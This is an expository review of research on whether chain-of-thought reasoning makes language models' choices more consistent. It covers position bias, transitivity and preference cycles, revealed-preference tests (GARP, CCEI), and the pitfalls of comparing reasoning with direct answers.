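# Effect of chain-of-thought reasoning on the consistency of language model choices

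## Choices, consistency and written reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people now ask such programs to choose between options, such as two job applicants or two investments. A user can ask for the choice immediately, which gives a direct answer, or ask the model to write out its reasoning first. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Experiments are needed to determine whether it makes a model's choices more consistent with one another, and the answer depends a good deal on what "consistent" means.

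Asking a model to reason before it answers can change its choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list, in four small models. A score of zero means no bias. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.305 when it answered directly and −1.141 when the prompt told it to explain its reasoning first. The change of sign means that reasoning led it to favour the opposite position. If it values two options about equally, it will therefore tend to pick one when it answers directly and the other when it reasons first. Each of the other three models kept the direction of its bias, but reasoning made the bias roughly three times as strong or more.

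### How a model arrives at a choice

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. At every step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the front-runners. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

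$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the only serious candidates are "A" and "B", and A's score is higher by 1, the model answers A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero the program picks the answer with the highest score, so the answer should always be A. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the answers more consistent, but the two scores remain just as close.

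In practice, a model's choices can vary between tries even at temperature zero. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral dilemmas, three times in each setting. The yes-or-no verdict varied between tries on zero to seven of the dilemmas, depending on the model and the setting, and some of the variation came from models running at temperature zero. This is probably partly because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the choice when two options are nearly tied.

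Written reasoning enters the process as more text. The model reads its own chain of thought just as it reads the user's question, and the final choice depends on both. If $q$ is the question, $r$ a possible chain of thought and $a$ an answer, then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

The probability of an answer is its probability after each possible chain of thought, averaged over all the chains the model might write. Suppose a model chooses A 60% of the time when it answers directly. If 90% of its chains of thought arrive at A, and each chain nearly determines the answer, then reasoning has made the choice more consistent. If only 60% arrive at A, the split is still 60 to 40, although a confident argument now accompanies every answer.

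*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting a chain of thought with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", could change its structure, its length and the accuracy of the result for the same question.

A chain of thought can be obtained through prompting or through a thinking mode. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, define chain-of-thought prompting as telling a model to reason in writing before it answers. The instruction can be very short. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on two-option choices, it begins "Think through your decision step by step", while the direct version tells the model to reply with only a letter. A thinking mode is a provider's setting that makes a model produce reasoning before its visible answer. Developers have trained the model for this by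 rewarding reasoning that ends in good answers, often on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Prompting only elicits an explanation, which any ordinary chat model can supply, so results from one method need not carry over to the other. Prompting is also the older method, and it is getting harder to compare with a direct answer because, as Ariel and colleagues point out, flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off.

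### Four things called consistency

In this literature, a model prefers A to B if it tends to choose A when a prompt offers both. The term doesn't imply that the model has feelings. Economists often summarise a set of preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number such that the chooser always takes the option with the higher number. In one fairly demanding sense, a model's choices are consistent if they fit some such function.

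A much weaker requirement is that the model give the same answer when asked the same question again, which is usually called decisiveness. A further requirement is that the answer stay the same under changes that should not matter. These include reordering the options, which can reveal position bias, and describing the same facts differently. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the description alone changes the choice.

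*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured decisiveness and sensitivity to irrelevant changes with a single gamble. The model chose between a 50% chance of 20 points and a sure amount, and it faced each of eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 points, 50 times. From these choices the researchers estimated the sure amount that the model treated as equal in value to the gamble, then measured how much this estimate moved between identical runs and after irrelevant changes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it moved by 0.03 points between identical runs and not at all when the options changed places. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it moved by 0.31 points between identical runs, by 0.95 when the options changed places, and by 1.46 depending on whether the eleven questions came together or one at a time. Larger movements mean less stability, although the paper's text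 calls Opus 5 the more stable model. Repeating the question without changing anything would have made Opus 5 look considerably more stable than it was.

Consistency also requires that separate choices fit together. Under the basic rule, transitivity, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A set of choices that breaks this rule, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is a preference cycle. A trader could exploit it by charging a small fee for each swap around the cycle, leaving the chooser with the original item and less money. For purchases under a budget, economists use a more elaborate consistency test, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and measure how close choices come to passing it with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

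Ordinary advice from a model can contain a preference cycle even when each answer looks sensible by itself. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a write-up of an experiment on four models, gives the example of a small business with two sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling A first, but when asked in a separate session what price the business should sell each lead for, it gives a higher price for B. If the prices were $200 for A and $250 for B, the business should prefer B to $225 and $225 to A. Those preferences form a cycle with the first recommendation, which ranks A above B.

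Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test whether a model that prefers outcome A to outcome B also prefers an improved version of A to B, as it should unless there is something odd about the case. They find that models usually choose the same side of a given pair nearly every time, but that these firm choices still contradict each other across pairs, which violates transitivity.

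A last kind of consistency, agreement between the stated reasons and the choice, applies only when a model writes out its reasoning. A model might argue for lead A and then recommend B, or reach the same verdict for different reasons each time. In Madur's experiment, the models labelled every verdict with an ethical theory. Switching on the thinking mode changed the label on 9 to 19% of the dilemmas, depending on the model, and the verdict on only 1 to 9%. This is weak evidence of post-hoc rationalization, reasoning that justifies a choice already settled. The models had six labels to choose from but only two verdicts, and the label varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 dilemmas even when nothing had changed between tries.

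A model can be decisive without being consistent in other ways. For example, a model that always picks the first option is perfectly decisive, but its choice changes whenever the options are swapped. Whether it appears transitive depends on how the tester orders the pairs. If the pairs are (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C), its choices rank A above B and B above C. If the last pair is written as (C, A), its choices form a cycle. Careful studies therefore show every pair in both orders.

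A model could pass every test so far and still give worthless advice. One that always recommended the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, and gave that as its reason, would make the same choice when asked again or when the options were reordered. Its preferences would never form a cycle, and its stated reasons would match its choices. Ajayi and colleagues make a similar point, arguing that trust in an autonomous agent requires values that are reasonable as well as coherent.

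A model that passes a consistency test on one question may fail the same test on the next. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a small Qwen model, which answered without a thinking mode, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt mentioned no deadline, the model's preference stayed the same after the options were swapped. When the researchers added a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month payment could meet, the model chose the ten-year payment about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options.

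### Should deliberation help?

There are reasons to expect chain-of-thought reasoning to make a language model's choices more consistent. Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, and are usually taken to mean that the fast kind makes errors and the slow kind catches them. Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, checked how widespread that interpretation is. They asked 16 doctoral students in economics or psychology to rate behaviours such as planning and impulsivity as rational or irrational, and another 16 to rate the same behaviours as cognitive or emotional. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95. In a commentary on Newell and Shanks (2014), *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo cite supporting evidence that logical reasoning got sharply worse when something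 else occupied people's conscious attention.

The argument extends fairly naturally to models. A model that answers directly must do so in one pass of computation over the question. With room to write, it can work out that lead A is worth $240 on average and lead B $280, and then choose B. If it does the same calculation every time, wording and order no longer affect its choice. Mikaelson and colleagues similarly attribute the greater stability of newer models to a greater tendency to calculate the expected value and follow it. However, this is their interpretation of a trend across different models, not a test of written reasoning.

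The opposite expectation is that deliberation brings in whatever considerations come to mind, which differ from one occasion to the next. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) describes how this could happen in people. Someone likes a Monet without quite knowing why. When asked for reasons, they mention what is easy to put into words, perhaps that a haystack is a dull subject, and they adopt the lower opinion those reasons imply until their original liking returns.

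Chains of thought can drift in a similar way. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) includes one in which a model must choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model writes that the task might be to name the worse option, repeats the instruction several times, and keeps returning to "But what's the question?" This is an extreme case that borders on overthinking, which is reasoning past the point where it helps.

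The best-known human evidence on this side is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In one study, 49 college students rated strawberry jams, and those who first analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than the others did. The correlation with the experts was 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons and 0.55 for those who did not, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. A second study, of 243 students choosing courses, had a similar result. But agreement with experts is not the same as consistency, and most of the jam tasters wrote their reasons only after trying all five jams, so muddled memories may explain part of the gap. A large experiment also tested the related idea of "unconscious thought", that people choose better after a distraction than after careful consideration, and found no such advantage.

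The poster study by Wilson and colleagues comes closer to measuring consistency, because it followed people over time. Forty-three students rated five posters and took one home. Among those who had not written reasons, 95% chose a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had. The other 36% took a humorous poster. Both groups liked their chosen posters equally well that day, but about three and a half weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with theirs.

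Lee, Amir and Ariely measured transitivity directly in five experiments. They showed people every possible pair from a set of eight or ten electronic gadgets and counted the three-way preference cycles. In each experiment, they pushed some participants towards relying on their emotional reactions. They did this in the first two experiments by showing pictures instead of names, and used a different method in each of the other three.

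| What differed | Participants | Mean cycles, more reliance on emotion | Mean cycles, less reliance on emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures or names of the products | 534 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a chance to win a chosen product | 75 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Colour or black-and-white pictures | 88 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| High or low trust in one's feelings (products shown as names) | 208 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Memorising ten digits or three while choosing | 40 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

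Random choice would give about 14 cycles with eight products and 30 with ten, so everyone was fairly consistent, but the difference is in the same direction in every row. A third group in the second experiment saw names and pictures together and made 1.2 cycles, hardly fewer than the group that saw names alone. This is evidence against the objection that pictures help people repeat themselves because they are easier to remember than names. The most striking result is that people's choices became more orderly when the memory task left them less capacity to deliberate. That experiment was also the smallest, and its result only just reaches statistical significance, as do the results for colour and for trust in feelings.

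The parallel with chains of thought is loose, because none of these participants wrote out reasons before choosing and a model's direct answer is not an emotional reaction. Still, the human studies suggest that the effect of deliberation depends on the kind of question. Deliberation seems to help with logic, where there is a right answer, and to add noise when people choose between gadgets or posters, which is a matter of taste. A model might then gain most from reasoning where it can calculate, or where its training left little room for dispute. Ajayi and colleagues report a similar pattern, in which reasoning improved coherence least on questions about religion and personal freedom.

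## How studies switch reasoning on and off, and what can distort the comparison

To measure how reasoning affects a model's choices, a researcher has to compare its choices with and without reasoning while keeping everything else the same. In practice, something else nearly always changes too, and study designs differ mainly in how much.

### Designs, from strongest to weakest

The strongest design is a same-weights comparison, in which the researcher turns the provider's thinking mode on or off without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Madur's experiment on moral dilemmas did this with five models. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of decision biases, did it with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. If choices differ more between the two modes than between repeats within one mode, the setting caused the difference, because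 the model has the same knowledge and training in both modes.

However, the setting may do more than add text. Developers train such models on examples of both modes, and behavior learned in one mode can carry over to the other. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small Qwen model: one on long reasoning, one on short answers and one on a mixture. On competition mathematics with reasoning switched off, the mixed copy wrote 2,971 tokens per answer and solved 77% of the problems, while the copy trained only on short answers wrote 430 tokens and solved 53%. Comparing the two settings therefore shows what a user gets by switching reasoning on, which is often the practical question, but it is weaker evidence about what the reasoning text itself contributes.

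A researcher can also keep the weights fixed and compare a prompt that asks for chain-of-thought reasoning with one that asks for a direct answer. Because wording alone can change a model's choice, it is sensible to try several versions of both prompts. When Ariel and colleagues did so for mathematics problems, the comparison was more sensitive to the wording of the direct-answer prompt. Rewording the instruction to reason reversed which of two models gained more from reasoning in about 2% of pairs, while rewording the request for a direct answer did so in 13% of pairs on grade-school problems and 9% on competition problems.

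Some studies vary the amount of reasoning over several levels. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave eight models the same 285 prompts, four times each in fresh conversations, and changed only the effort setting. If consistency rises steadily with the amount of reasoning, it is harder to attribute the rise to a side effect of turning reasoning on. However, the setting often doesn't control how much a model reasons, and in those cases the argument fails.

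A sibling comparison compares a model trained to reason with a related model that was not. Kraishan needed this design for DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking model because both kept reasoning when told to stop, so they were compared with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct respectively. But siblings differ in training as well as in whether they reason on a given question. Across seven model families, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from thinking models and 3–15% of responses from their counterparts. Self-correction may be part of how reasoning works, but the training that produces it could also change which options a model favours when it answers directly.

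There is direct evidence that differences in training can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested two chat models that different organisations had built from the same Llama 3.1 base. Neither model wrote out any reasoning before choosing. Pressure made one of them act against its own moral judgment slightly more often, and had no detectable effect on the other. If one of them had been the reasoning model in a comparison, a careless reader would have attributed this difference to chain of thought.

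Comparisons of unrelated models are the weakest evidence, because the models also differ in size, training data and age. The trend towards stability in newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues reported, described earlier, comes from this kind of comparison. It can suggest that reasoning helps but can't establish that it does, because many other things improved over the same period.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

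A model may reason even when the researcher asks for a direct answer. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, the experimenters asked for the answer alone, showed examples of bare answers or simply posed the question, but did nothing to prevent the model from reasoning in its response. Any reasoning in those responses makes the two sides of the comparison more alike, so the measured effect of reasoning is too small.

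Ariel and colleagues compared two ways of getting a direct answer from 29 models with public weights. For a requested answer, they prompted the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room to reason.

On competition mathematics, 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens. A language model judge found a reasoning step in 68% of a sample of these long answers and in almost none of the short ones. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of answers to grade-school problems were long.

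The researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its thinking mode off. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with requested answers and by 16.0 points compared with forced ones. The model, the questions and the reasoning prompt were the same in both cases. The difference comes mostly from the 79% of requested answers that were long. If those answers already had the full benefit of reasoning, only the other 21% had anything left to gain, and the expected improvement would be

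$$(1 - 0.79) \times 16.0 \approx 3.4 \text{ points},$$

which is close to the 2.7 observed.

These figures measure accuracy, but the same leak of reasoning into answers would also shrink a measured difference in consistency. The leak is probably smaller in most preference tests, because they ask for A or B. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on their lowest thinking setting and found visible reasoning in 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions and nearly all answers to open-ended ones.

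How often a model reasons visibly also depends on the subject. On four-option questions, one Qwen model did so in 4% of answers about the humanities and 60% of answers about science and mathematics. A choice between two lotteries can be worked out with arithmetic, so a "direct" choice between lotteries is more likely to contain reasoning than one between posters.

Beginning a model's reply for it can keep it from reasoning before it answers, but can also make the answer less accurate. Lei and colleagues found that a strict instruction to answer directly left visible reasoning in only 0.12% of answers to yes-or-no questions. When they then began the reply for four of the models, accuracy fell another nine points. Lost reasoning can hardly explain that drop, since the instruction had already removed almost all of it. Beginning the reply can also raise accuracy. One model tested by Ariel and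 colleagues rarely reasoned when only asked for a direct answer, yet it solved 51% of competition problems when they began its reply and 36% when they didn't.

This sort of damage is harder to notice when a choice has no right answer. Reblitz-Richardson checked for it by comparing the forced letter from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with the answer the model gave when free to write. The two agreed 69% of the time, or 77% when the amount of reasoning was the same, both below the 80% threshold the study had set in advance. Forcing an answer may therefore change which option the model chooses. It seems best to collect both forced and requested direct answers, and to report how often the model wrote a long answer when asked for a direct one.

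The problem is growing because users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models. To get a direct answer from one, researchers must ask for it in the prompt or write the start of the reply themselves. For this reason, Madur used Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Flash's lowest setting, "minimal", reduces reasoning without fully turning it off. The cleanest comparisons of the same weights with and without reasoning therefore tend to come from models smaller or older than the best available.

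### A requested limit is not a dose

Measuring the effect of reasoning requires knowing how much each model produced, but studies often report only how much the researcher requested. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different providers, and recorded how many reasoning tokens each model actually produced.

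| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

The figures are averages per call. Claude stayed within every limit and never came near the larger ones. OpenAI's models accept only a general effort level, so OpenRouter converted the limits into levels, and all three limits produced nearly the same small amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 went over the 1,024 limit in 79% of calls, and Qwen3 did so in 52%. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 increased the amount of reasoning by 42% for Claude, 4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2% for GPT-5.1.

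A study that reported only the limits would appear to have tested GPT-5.1 with four amounts of reasoning when it had tested two. If the model's choices were equally consistent at the three higher limits, that wouldn't show whether more reasoning helps, because the model reasoned about the same amount at all three.

The effort settings that replace numerical limits in some models have the same weakness. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning problem. The number of reasoning tokens hardly changed between low and high effort on arithmetic, and changed somewhat more, though still modestly, on tasks that called for longer reasoning. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much a model can reason, while training largely determines how much of that limit it uses. Raising the limit therefore has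 no effect on a model that was already stopping short of it.

Differences between providers are larger still. Madur used light reasoning settings throughout, but average reasoning length per call was 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84 for GPT-5.5, 532 for Gemini 3 Flash, 912 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B. That range runs from a sentence or two to several pages. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is still fair. But if reasoning changes Qwen's choices more than Claude's, the cause could be a difference between the models or the fact that Qwen produced eighty times as much reasoning text.

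Kraishan rightly recommends reporting realized tokens, the number a model actually generates, but these counts can be misleading. Models tend to write more when a question is hard for them, and hard questions may produce unstable choices however long the reasoning is. A plain correlation between length and instability could therefore make reasoning look harmful. Kraishan reduced this problem by calculating a separate trend for each question, which compares the question with itself at different reasoning lengths.

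### Decisiveness can pass for coherence

Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. These preferences are transitive, but they are mild, so the model expresses each one only with probability $p$, independently of the others. A preference cycle can appear in two ways. The model might express the first two preferences and reverse the third, giving A over B, B over C and C over A, which has probability $p^2(1-p)$. Or it might reverse the first two and express the third, with probability $(1-p)^2p$. The total is

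$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.6$ the model produces a cycle 24% of the time, barely below the 25% expected from random choices. At $p = 0.95$ it does so less than 5% of the time. If reasoning raised $p$ from 0.6 to 0.95, cycles would fall by four-fifths even though the model's ranking of the three options had not changed. Lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.14 would have the same effect without any reasoning.

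Sharper choices can make a model look less consistent. If a model leans towards A over B, B over C and C over A, its underlying preferences form a cycle. If it independently picks the favoured option in each pair with probability $p$, the chance of seeing a cycle is $p^3 + (1-p)^3$, which rises from 28% at $p = 0.6$ to 86% at $p = 0.95$. Because sharpening brings out whatever pattern was already there, a change in the number of cycles doesn't by itself show that reasoning made the underlying preferences more or less consistent.

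Reasoning does not always make a model more decisive. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) asked two models the same questions about medical images three times at the same temperature. Switching on the thinking mode lowered agreement between the three rounds by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. The questions have right answers, so the study did not test preferences, but its results show that researchers need to measure decisiveness in both modes. They should also use the same temperature in both, though providers sometimes prevent this. Anthropic's thinking mode did not accept a temperature of zero when Madur ran the experiment, so a study that used zero for Claude's direct answers could not have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of temperature.

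The most obvious control is to ask every question many times and look for cycles in the majority choices, but this takes a lot of repeats. At $p = 0.6$, the majority of 25 answers matches the true preference about 85% of the time, and cycles still appear in about 13% of triples. With 101 answers per pair, the cycle rate drops to about 2%. Another check, which needs fewer answers, is to estimate $p$ for each pair and test whether there are more cycles than those probabilities alone would produce.

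Researchers who show each pair of options in both orders should first analyze the results for each order separately. If they pool the results, a model that always picks the first option appears to choose at random. Reasoning that only reduced position bias could then appear to make preferences firmer.

Noise models do this more formally. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variable choices are not irrational in themselves, since a chooser may make occasional errors or draw on several rankings. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses a test for each possibility. One is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. The mildly transitive model in the example passes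 this test whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.95.

The other test asks whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, each of them transitive. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. So if a mixture is responsible, the probabilities of those three choices can add up to no more than 2:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

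A model may lean towards A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it makes each of these choices 60% of the time, the three probabilities add up to 1.8. This is below the triangle inequality's limit of 2, so the model passes that test, although it fails weak stochastic transitivity. If it makes each choice 95% of the time, the sum is 2.85 and it fails both tests. Reasoning that makes a model more decisive can therefore change the result of even a test designed for noisy choices, so a study should report the underlying probabilities along with the result.

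Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, combined most of these controls. They asked seven models to choose between every pair from sets of 50 items, such as jokes or people in moral dilemmas, in both orders and with four different wordings. They then estimated how large the violations of transitivity could be if each model had one ranking plus independent random noise. The actual violations were larger in nearly all cases, even within a single wording and order, so random noise around one ranking does not explain at least some of the models' incoherence. The experiment did not switch reasoning on and off, but running the same analysis on one model in both modes would show whether reasoning does more than sharpen its choices.

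### Missing answers and filler text

Long reasoning can reach the limit on the length of the whole reply before the model gives its answer. Ariel and colleagues allowed eight models 30,720 tokens in their thinking modes, and the limit still cut off 11% of replies to grade-school mathematics problems, including 42% of one model's. They counted these replies as wrong. Thinking modes averaged 85% accuracy, compared with 96% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and most of the gap came from the models with many unfinished replies. Kraishan partly avoided this problem by reserving extra tokens for the answer on top of the reasoning limit.

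A scoring program can fail to read a finished answer. In Ariel and colleagues' study, one large Qwen model usually gave its direct answers to grade-school problems as a bare number, without the box that the prompt called for. Its measured accuracy was 11% with a strict scorer and 40% with a more lenient one. Reasoning therefore seemed to add 85 percentage points under the strict scorer but 57 under the lenient one, because of formatting.

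In a preference study, an unusable reply can't be marked wrong, so researchers usually drop it. This is harmless when there are few such replies, as in Madur's experiment, where 37 of 3,000 calls failed or came back malformed. But the missing answers may not be a random sample. Kraishan excluded 7.2% of replies from Qwen3-Instruct because they gave a quantity instead of an option number, and most of these came from questions about one particular bias. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models told to answer without reasoning are more likely to reason anyway on hard problems, so discarding those replies leaves an easier set. In a preference study, the discarded pairs would probably be the close calls, and whichever mode lost more of them would look more consistent than it was.

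The last control separates the effect of a chain of thought's content from the effect of its length. Every extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, so a benefit from reasoning might come from the added computation alone. To test this, researchers replace the reasoning with filler that has the same number of tokens, such as rows of dots or a count from 1 to 100. If real reasoning changes the model's choices and filler does not, the content is responsible.

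Filler can itself improve a model's answers, however. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, but only when it came between the question and the answer. A study that compares reasoning only with filler could therefore miss the benefit of extra computation, while one that compares it only with a direct answer could attribute to the content of the reasoning a gain that filler would also have produced. Separating these effects requires all three conditions. Instead of meaningless filler, Reblitz-Richardson used a written task of equal length on an unrelated subject, which is closer in form to ordinary reasoning but may introduce distractions.

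## Budget-choice tests of rationality

Economists can test whether choices are consistent without judging any single choice right or wrong. In each round, the chooser divides 100 points between two accounts. Points convert to money at a different rate in each account, and the rates change from round to round. In a test of attitudes to risk, each account then has a 50% chance of being the one that pays out. In a test of generosity, one account belongs to the chooser and the other to a stranger. After about 25 rounds, the researcher checks whether one fixed set of preferences could explain all the choices.

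### From contradictory purchases to a score

The exchange rates act as prices. If a point buys half a dollar in account A, a dollar there costs two points. For a smaller example, suppose a model has only 10 points. In one round, a unit of A costs 2 points and a unit of B costs 1, and the model buys 4 units of A and 2 of B. In another round, the prices are reversed, and it buys 2 units of A and 4 of B. The model spends all 10 points each time, but in each round the bundle it bought in the other round would have cost only 8.

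In the first round, the model chose (4, 2), although it could have bought (2, 4) and had 2 points left over for more of either good. In the second round, it chose (2, 4), although it could have bought (4, 2) and had points left over. If the model prefers more to less, no fixed preference explains both choices.

To state the rule in general, let $p_t$ be the prices in round $t$ and $x_t$ the bundle chosen in that round. The cost of round $s$'s bundle at round $t$'s prices is then $p_t \cdot x_s$. The bundle $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if the chooser took $x_t$ when $x_s$ was affordable:

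$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t.$$

If $x_s$ was strictly cheaper, the preference is strict. Preferences can also form a chain: if $x_1$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_2$, and $x_2$ to $x_3$, then $x_1$ is revealed preferred to $x_3$. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions along any such chain. Whenever $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, $x_t$ must not have been strictly cheaper than $x_s$ in the round when the chooser took $x_s$:

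$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s.$$

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains them all. The theorem reduces a search through infinitely many possible functions to a finite list of inequalities. For each round there must be a number $u_t$, the utility of the chosen bundle, and a positive number $\lambda_t$, roughly the value of an extra point, such that for every pair of rounds

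$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

In the example, these inequalities become $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so no utility function fits.

GARP itself gives only a pass or a fail. To measure how badly a chooser fails, economists shrink every budget by a factor $e$ and count a comparison only if the rejected bundle was affordable with the smaller budget:

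$$p_t \cdot x_s \le e\,(p_t \cdot x_t).$$

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest $e$ at which no contradictions remain. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink to 80%, and the CCEI is 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets a CCEI of 0.9 to mean that, whatever well-behaved utility function the chooser has, it could have been just as well off in at least one round with a budget about 10% smaller.

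A score of 1 almost always means that the choices pass GARP. The exception is a contradiction in which the rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties practically impossible.

### Models score well without a thinking mode

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first such test of a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The model made 25 choices in each of four domains, dividing points between two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set of choices 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. In one variation, they stated the price of a unit in points instead of the number of units per point, which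 leaves the budget unchanged. In another, they replaced free division with a list of 11 options.

| Domain | People, original format | GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

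The figures are average CCEI scores. In the original format, the model passed GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the domain. People's scores also fell when the format changed, but by less. The model's near-perfect consistency therefore depended on how the prices were written.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model completed 100 simulations per condition. In the standard condition, the model received the 25 rounds one at a time in a continuing conversation and could divide the points freely. A second condition put all 25 rounds in a single prompt, and a third offered 21 options per round.

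| Model and domain | One round at a time | All rounds in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
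| Qwen2.5 7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, people's average scores range from 0.881 to 0.980 on the risk task and from 0.860 to 0.967 on the social task. The two large models scored above both ranges in every format. The small models did about as well as people in the standard format and often worse in the others.

Wang and colleagues suggest that putting everything in one prompt may hurt the small models because it gives less support for step-by-step reasoning. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't confirm it, because a single prompt also makes the model keep track of 25 sets of prices at once, which is difficult in itself. All the conditions required answers in a structured data format, which probably left little room for written reasoning.

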